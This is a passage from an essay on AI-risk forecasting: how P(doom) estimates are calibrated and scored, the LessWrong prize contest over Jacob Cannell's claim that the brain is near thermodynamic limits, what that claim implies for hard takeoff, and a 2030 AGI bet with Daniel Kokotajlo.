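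A forecast depends on its starting probability as well as on the evidence. Moving from 50 to 99 per cent takes evidence that is 99 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not, and moving from 50 down to 0.4 per cent takes evidence that is 249 times more likely if it is not. Superforecasters do not need such evidence if they start from a low base rate, and Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether they had done so. A commenter on the 2023 question noted that going from 0.01 to 1 per cent takes more evidence than going from 10 to 90 per cent. The person who asked that question was content with any probability between 10 and 90 per cent and thought greater confidence went beyond what anyone understood.

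The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, also penalises overconfidence heavily. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If doom doesn't happen, the penalty is 4.6 for someone who said 99 per cent and 2.3 for someone who said 90 per cent. If it does happen, the penalty for saying 99 per cent is only about 0.1 smaller. Saying 99 per cent therefore gives a lower expected penalty than saying 90 per cent only if the true chance of doom is above about 96 per cent.

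Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.4 per cent must also think there is at most a 4 per cent chance that new evidence will ever raise their estimate to 10 per cent, because otherwise their estimate should already be higher.

### The numbers people give now

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. By October the term P(doom) was "suddenly mainstream" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, cited Wikipedia's figure of 10 to 25 per cent for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and described it as the chance of "something bad happening", which is broader than extinction.

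Even one person's figures can be hard to compare. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying he would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes a statement he made in April 2024, which put "the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent, with no time limit. The paper's own position, which is also MIRI's, is that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone who accepts this conditional claim can still have a modest P(doom) if they expect nobody to build it that way.

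Superforecasters' median estimate was still far lower, at 0.15 per cent by 2100, in a survey published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, though participants gave their estimates as intuitive impressions rather than worked-out forecasts. The median is extreme by Gietelink Oldenziel's standard, unlike the figures from Hubinger, Amodei and Hinton.

Several critics of Hubinger's post would reject 10 per cent as well. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such figures. The article also restated Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily the time limit gets lost. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, added that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls the practice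 "pseudo-quantification". These objections apply equally to 0.4 per cent, which sounds more cautious but has no more data behind it.

The usual defence of P(doom) estimates, that they only report a degree of belief, cannot help decide which ones are justified. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, such probabilities must be consistent with one another but need not match anything in the world. By that standard, 99.9 per cent is as permissible as 10. The public also understands these estimates differently. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, wrote that among insiders a 20 per cent chance of doom means roughly "it seems unlikely but far from impossible". Other people assume that an expert reached the figure by an established procedure, as with a rain forecast or the odds of surviving surgery.

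The exact probability hardly matters for some decisions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did not know how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculated that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, even the 0.12 per cent that Gietelink Oldenziel found ridiculous amounts to about ten million expected deaths, which is enough to justify a lot of research. The exact probability matters more for a proposal to stop building advanced AI, because people then have to weigh the risk against everything they would give up.

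Gietelink Oldenziel does not seem to have published a figure. In the dialogue he called the probability of doom "substantial" if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work) arrives. He admitted that working on the risk biased him, and that people in his circles sometimes compete to be the gloomiest. Elsewhere on LessWrong he said that Yudkowsky occasionally sounds too sure of doom, on the grounds that nobody can know, not that doom is unlikely. That puts him somewhere between 1 and 99 per cent, like most of the people he was arguing about except the superforecasters.

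## How close the brain is to physical limits, and when AGI will come

How much people worry about AI often depends on how suddenly they expect it to pass human ability. Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff, in which an AI slightly smarter than people quickly improves itself into something far beyond them, partly because he thinks the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, thinks the brain is close to that limit.

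Gietelink Oldenziel found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't tell whether it was right, and he was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. On 26 April 2023 he posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which received 123 points and 170 comments, more than four times as many comments as any other post he wrote or co-wrote in the next two years.

He would consider only technical arguments, not speculation about AI doom. He also promised to reward entries for moving the debate forward rather than for being right, so winning would not prove that an entry was correct. The rule was sensible for a judge who called himself a layman, since it is easier to see that an objection is new than that it is correct. Cannell supported the idea and matched the prize.

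### The Landauer limit

The dispute starts from a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. The cell now has one possible state instead of two. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat. Erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

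At body temperature, 310 K, this comes to about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that uses 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Cannell uses a figure of about 10¹⁴ operations a second at the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, so the limit allows nearly 70 million erasures per operation. If each operation only erased one bit, the brain would be tens of millions of times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell has to show that a synaptic operation needs far more energy than erasing one bit.

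### Cannell's argument

In *Brain Efficiency* he first argues that kT ln 2 is enough energy only for a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. A fast and reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly 50 times kT ln 2 at room temperature.

Cannell compares a synapse to a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, a more complex operation than flipping a switch. He estimates that the larger synapses have a precision of about 8 bits, or 256 distinguishable levels. The brain represents these levels by numbers of particles. A count of N independent, noisy particles fluctuates by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's estimate is about 100,000, at a tenth of an electronvolt each, which comes to 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses.

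Cannell then models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile uses one bit's worth of energy whenever it copies a bit from its neighbour. That gives about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) to send one bit one millimetre, or about 10 femtojoules at low voltage with complex error correction. Losses in real chips fall in this range, which he takes as good evidence for the model. He gets about 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

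These minimums add up to 1 or 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size. He thinks the brain is slow because a large memory running slowly is more useful than a small one running fast on the same energy. A brain running a million times faster would need about 10 megawatts.

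If hardware could still become a million times more efficient after AI matched the brain, that improvement would take about two decades at the usual rate, and a clever AI might achieve it much faster. If the brain is near the physical limit, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time AI matches it. Cannell thinks software offers limited gains too, because evolution tuned the brain's learning algorithms as well as its hardware. In a later comment, Cannell wrote that if progress is slow, "we naturally get many shots" at aligning AI, for instance by testing it in simulations.

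### What the entrants attacked

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he could not see how anything as wasteful as a synapse could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Each nerve signal that crosses one releases about 10,000 molecules, and the cell then has to collect them and pump thousands of ions back out. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why the work needs 10,000-fold redundancy. The √N rule explains the redundancy for a device that computes with noisy particles, but it doesn't explain why a computer has to work that way.

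The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil had already made this point in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs to erase only 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts, whereas Cannell claimed that thousands were required. DaemonicSigil also argued that when a computer erases a bit, it can recover most of the energy that kept the bit reliable. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy.

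Cannell replied that he had only meant conventional computers, which throw away each bit's energy. Reversible computers avoid erasing bits and might do much better, but hardly anyone works on them and errors build up in them. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. Gietelink Oldenziel took his side at first and thought the critic had retreated to exotic machines. But Cannell's concession is a large one, because a limit on the machines people know how to build is much weaker than a law of thermodynamics, especially when the question is what a superhuman AI could design.

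Steven Byrnes disputed the account of ordinary wires, where Cannell could not appeal to that distinction. Byrnes described a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere at once. Neighbouring parts of the wire never differ in voltage, so there is nothing to overwrite and Landauer's reasoning does not apply. He wanted to use the standard formulas for resistance and electrical noise instead of tiles.

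Another entrant, Ege Erdil, suggested testing the claim on a real cable, though he doubted that the cable would break the bound. The user spxtr did the calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt input signal. The cable loses a little over nine-tenths of that power as heat. The signal that arrives can carry about 160 billion bits a second, according to Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum of 10.

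The coaxial cable shows that thermodynamics sets no such minimum for wires in general. It leaves open whether the very thin wires in a chip or a brain could be much more efficient, and Cannell had said in the thread that dense circuits need thin wires. But spxtr attributed the 10 to 100 femtojoules seen in chips to various engineering constraints. On that view, the match that impressed Cannell reflects present chip design and might not hold for a better one.

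Someone else found a simpler mistake in Cannell's calculation that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its radius would reach about 1,180 K. He had used the formula for an object that cools only by radiating, but blood carries heat away from the brain, as heat sinks and air do for chips.

### What Gietelink Oldenziel concluded

On 24 July 2023 he named Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes as the four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Gietelink Oldenziel, Cannell and Eli Tyre paid each winner $150. DaemonicSigil won for a long post on the time and energy needed to erase a bit, and Erdil for repeatedly pinning down what the two sides disagreed about.

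Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but he was now "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model "likely invalid" and said he had not realised how far Cannell differed from established physics. He still found many of the points about trade-offs in the design of brains and computers sensible. He also praised the debate. When a participant who worked in nanoelectronics called Cannell's view a "crackpot theory" and tried to leave, Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether there was some way they would feel comfortable continuing.

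Two physicists whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2020 would probably have agreed with the winners. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel said that useful computers are nowhere near Landauer's limit, and that getting close to it is a very hard engineering problem that brains have probably not solved either. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert expected the machinery that sends one bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit. Both were talking about the absolute limit, so they do not contradict Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines.

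Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to run a similar contest on Yudkowsky's views about nanotechnology. Readers liked the idea and one offered money, but another asked who would defend those views. The first contest had depended on Cannell, who answered objections at great length and paid part of the prize to his critics.

### From the brain to AI progress

One commenter on the prize post accepted essentially all of Cannell's physics but still thought it was nowhere near enough to rule out a hard takeoff. The simplest good reason for that view is that energy is cheap. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes wrote that he had stayed out of the dispute until the prize because he didn't think it directly mattered for AI risk. A comment under the prize post, apparently his, explained that an AI using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost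 less to run than the minimum wage. For a 20-watt brain, that means 20 kilowatts, or about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cannell largely agreed, except about robots, which have to carry their power supply. He calculated that the whole world's power production could run only 250 million such AIs, but said that the supply of GPUs, the chips that run AI, was by far the tighter constraint.

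Efficient hardware can also run inefficient software. A chip rated at a given number of floating-point operations per second can multiply or add that many pairs of numbers each second, whichever pairs the user chooses. A reader of *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that a count of synaptic operations doesn't imply the same flexibility. Each operation might be as efficient as possible while the brain uses far more of them than thinking requires. Cannell had answered a similar objection by saying that people rate GPUs without asking how well a program uses them. That is a fair defence of his hardware measure, but it doesn't show whether the brain's software is efficient.

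He called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" and based it largely on his record of predicting that larger neural networks would succeed. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, takes a very different view, estimating that better software could probably match the effect of about a trillion times more computing power. The brain also evolved under limits on skull size and food. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared brains and AI to birds and planes. The reader argued that a design can be excellent by one measure of efficiency and poor by another, and that much of the value of AI may come from changing the measure.

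Cannell said he was mainly arguing against the scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code on ordinary hardware and becomes vastly more capable. A critic replied that rewriting code does not change the hardware's energy efficiency, so the physical limit on that efficiency is irrelevant. Cannell answered that the enormous gains Yudkowsky predicts have to come from somewhere, and that Yudkowsky himself had cited the brain's thermodynamic inefficiency. The physics is therefore a good reply to Yudkowsky's argument from the brain's inefficiency, but a weak reason to expect slow progress. Cannell's mistakes do not make a hard takeoff likely either, because an AI that designs a far better chip still has to get it manufactured.

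### The bet with Daniel Kokotajlo

None of Gietelink Oldenziel's marked questions since March 2023 is about when AGI will come, but he had already bet on the timing. He announced in a LessWrong comment that he had paid the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo $1,000 that day, and that Kokotajlo would pay him back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there was no AGI in 2030. The comment seems to date from mid-2022, since the two agreed to settle the bet on "6/7/2030" and a reader who gave even odds for 2030 described AGI as about eight years away.

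Ramana Kumar, the arbiter, has to decide whether "there is convincing evidence that there is an operational Artificial General Intelligence" on that date. The guidelines require a system that can, at least in theory, equal or outperform any human in virtually all relevant domains. It should turn vague instructions into tasks and carry them out, and solve hard open problems in mathematics that resemble nothing in its training data. It should also match people at reasoning about causes and withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail at least as well as they do. The list is deliberately incomplete, and Kumar may change the criteria as people learn more about intelligence.

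Without discounting, Gietelink Oldenziel comes out ahead on average only if the chance of no AGI is above 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent. But he gave up the money for about eight years, so a 10 per cent gain is about 1.2 per cent a year. If he could have earned 1 per cent a year after inflation elsewhere, the break-even chance rises to about 98 per cent. At 2 per cent, he would have done better to invest the money elsewhere even if he was certain to win the bet.

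The calculation changes if he expected money to be useless to him after AGI. Savings would then be worthless in futures with AGI too, so he only had to compare betting with saving in futures without it. The bet would beat any investment earning less than 1.2 per cent, however likely he thought AGI was. He may also have enjoyed the bet for its own sake. The bet suggests that he thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely, but it doesn't show how unlikely.

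Kokotajlo needed much less confidence. In an earlier exchange, a reader calculated from his forecasts that he gave AGI a 39 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. At that probability, he would expect to repay about $670 of a $1,000 loan.

With three and a half years to go, the mathematical condition looks much easier to meet than it did in 2022. AI systems now solve famous open problems, and *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI in the year's main evidence. Handling vague instructions may be the harder test. The episode's summary describes experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and it lists messy practical work as a remaining gap. Gietelink Oldenziel expected roughly this order, writing that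 scale alone might soon let AI beat people at clearly defined tasks with plenty of data, but that AGI should also manage vague tasks with little data.

The odds have probably moved against him. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. A straight line between those figures gives a chance of about a third by mid-2030, which would make his claim on Kokotajlo worth a little over $700 on average. But Metaculus defines AGI by four fixed conditions, and Kumar could easily be harder to satisfy.

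Gietelink Oldenziel does not seem to have said whether he would accept the same terms today. Kokotajlo became more confident, at least for a time. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when he worked at OpenAI, he gave a median estimate of four years until AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. Erdil, who had won part of the prize for challenging Cannell's limits, gave 40 years.
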